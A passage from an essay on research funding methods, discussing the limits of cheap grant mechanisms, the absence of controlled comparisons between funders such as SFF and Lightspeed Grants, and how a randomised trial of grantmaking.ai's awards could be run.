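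The cheap methods are good at finding unusual projects and at giving a person a few months to try one, but they don't sustain large agendas well. Researchers who need funding for ten people for five years still have to convince one of the few very large funders. Longer grants would be the simplest improvement. SFF could, for example, fund some organisations for three years instead of one, although with the same budget it could then support fewer of them.

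### Almost no controlled comparisons

Almost nobody has compared any of these methods with a control group. The judgements in the table are based on how each method works and who received money, which isn't enough to tell whether a method led to better research than ordinary grant-making would have. SFF's 2026 round grew mostly because of how much two rich people decided to give, so its growth isn't evidence of better research either.

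The closest thing to a comparison came in 2023, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Habryka's earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants, ran at the same time. According to SFF, the two had similar applicants and the same largest funder, Tallinn, but different evaluators. Someone could still check what became of the projects that only one of them supported, but since both used the S-process, this would compare two groups of evaluators, not two methods.

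A randomised trial would be fairly easy to run. Suppose grantmaking.ai had drawn its 33 winners at random from the 91 endorsed applications and followed all the applicants for three years. If 80 per cent of the winners and 50 per cent of the others were still working on their agendas, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. A trial of this size could not reliably detect a smaller difference, such as 60 against 50 per cent, so several funders would have to pool their results. Outside researchers would still have to judge whether the surviving agendas had produced anything worth knowing.
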